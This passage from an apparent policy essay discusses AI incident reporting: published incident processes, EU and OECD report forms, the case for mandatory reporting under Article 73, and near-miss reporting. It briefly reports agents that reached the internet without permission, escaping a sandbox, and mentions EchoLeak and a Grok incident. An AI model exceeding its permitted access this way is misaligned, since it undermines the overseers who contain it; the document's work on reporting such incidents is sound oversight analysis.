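Eight of the 11 companies surveyed clearly described a bug bounty. Six described a channel for reporting problems, and four described a way for employees to raise concerns. Only about half had a dedicated process for responding to incidents. OpenAI's framework mentioned an incident plan without operational details, and the company's response to the warnings in May and June 2026 suggests that those details mattered. The survey covers only what companies publish, so some may do more in private.

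The report forms differ in how much information they collect about causes. The European Commission's form has fields for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions for the final report. The OECD's form includes a question at the outset about whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and lists categories such as human error and intentional misuse. Even simple fields can be ambiguous. For example, the Commission's form has a field for the end date but doesn't explain whether the incident ends when the company fixes the system or when the harm stops.

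The paper proposes its own form, on which the reporter marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit AI incidents well. For example, the pharmacy could estimate that about 40 parents had received a wrong dose without claiming to know who they were. But nobody has yet tested the form on real incidents, and the paper is more useful as a list of unsolved problems than as evidence about which kind of reporting works.

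One problem with reporting incidents is how to count them. Forty wrong answers from one faulty prompt could be one incident or forty. Forty reports might overwhelm an authority, so a single report that states the number of people affected seems more useful.

### For and against mandatory reporting

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one purpose of mandatory reporting. An authority that receives reports from many companies can notice a pattern that no single company could see. For example, if ten pharmacies use the same model and each has one wrong dose, each may regard it as bad luck. The guidance is also meant to make providers clearly accountable for their systems.

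Companies have already learned from each other's disclosures at least once, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. But this depended on Hugging Face noticing the intrusion and publicising it. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because they look worse than companies that hide their failures. Requiring every company to report incidents removes much of that disadvantage.

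Companies reasonably worry that a report written within days could become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives lawyers a reason to make it vague. According to act legal, the Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but it doesn't stop a court from considering the facts in the report. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, which protects companies somewhat better but also keeps the details from victims and researchers.

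Early reports can also be wrong. Anthropic revised its explanation of its breaches twice in six weeks, and xAI gave several explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts. This is a good reason to let companies explain the cause in a later report, as Article 73 allows. But it is a weak argument against early reporting, because within 15 days a company can usually say what happened, when it started, which version of the model was running and what it has done to contain the harm.

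A detailed report might also teach attackers how to exploit a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. A company can report a flaw to an authority without publishing it, and Microsoft kept EchoLeak private for five months while it worked on a repair. But Article 73 requires national authorities to pass every report to the Commission, which adds to the risk of a leak. A first report could describe the harm and leave out the exact steps of the attack until the company has repaired the flaw. The public could then learn from summaries such as the anonymised one that California must publish each year from 2027.

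Legislators also have to decide whether to require companies to report near misses. Some researchers at Georgetown University want companies to report every incident and near miss, however small. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk fields routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. They also warn that a broader reporting duty would mean more work for companies and authorities. Reporting every near miss would be impractical for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

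A short list of reportable near misses seems more workable, starting with agents that get out of a sandbox. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If that had been reportable, they would have had a deadline for telling someone outside the company, though an authority might not have understood the warning in time.
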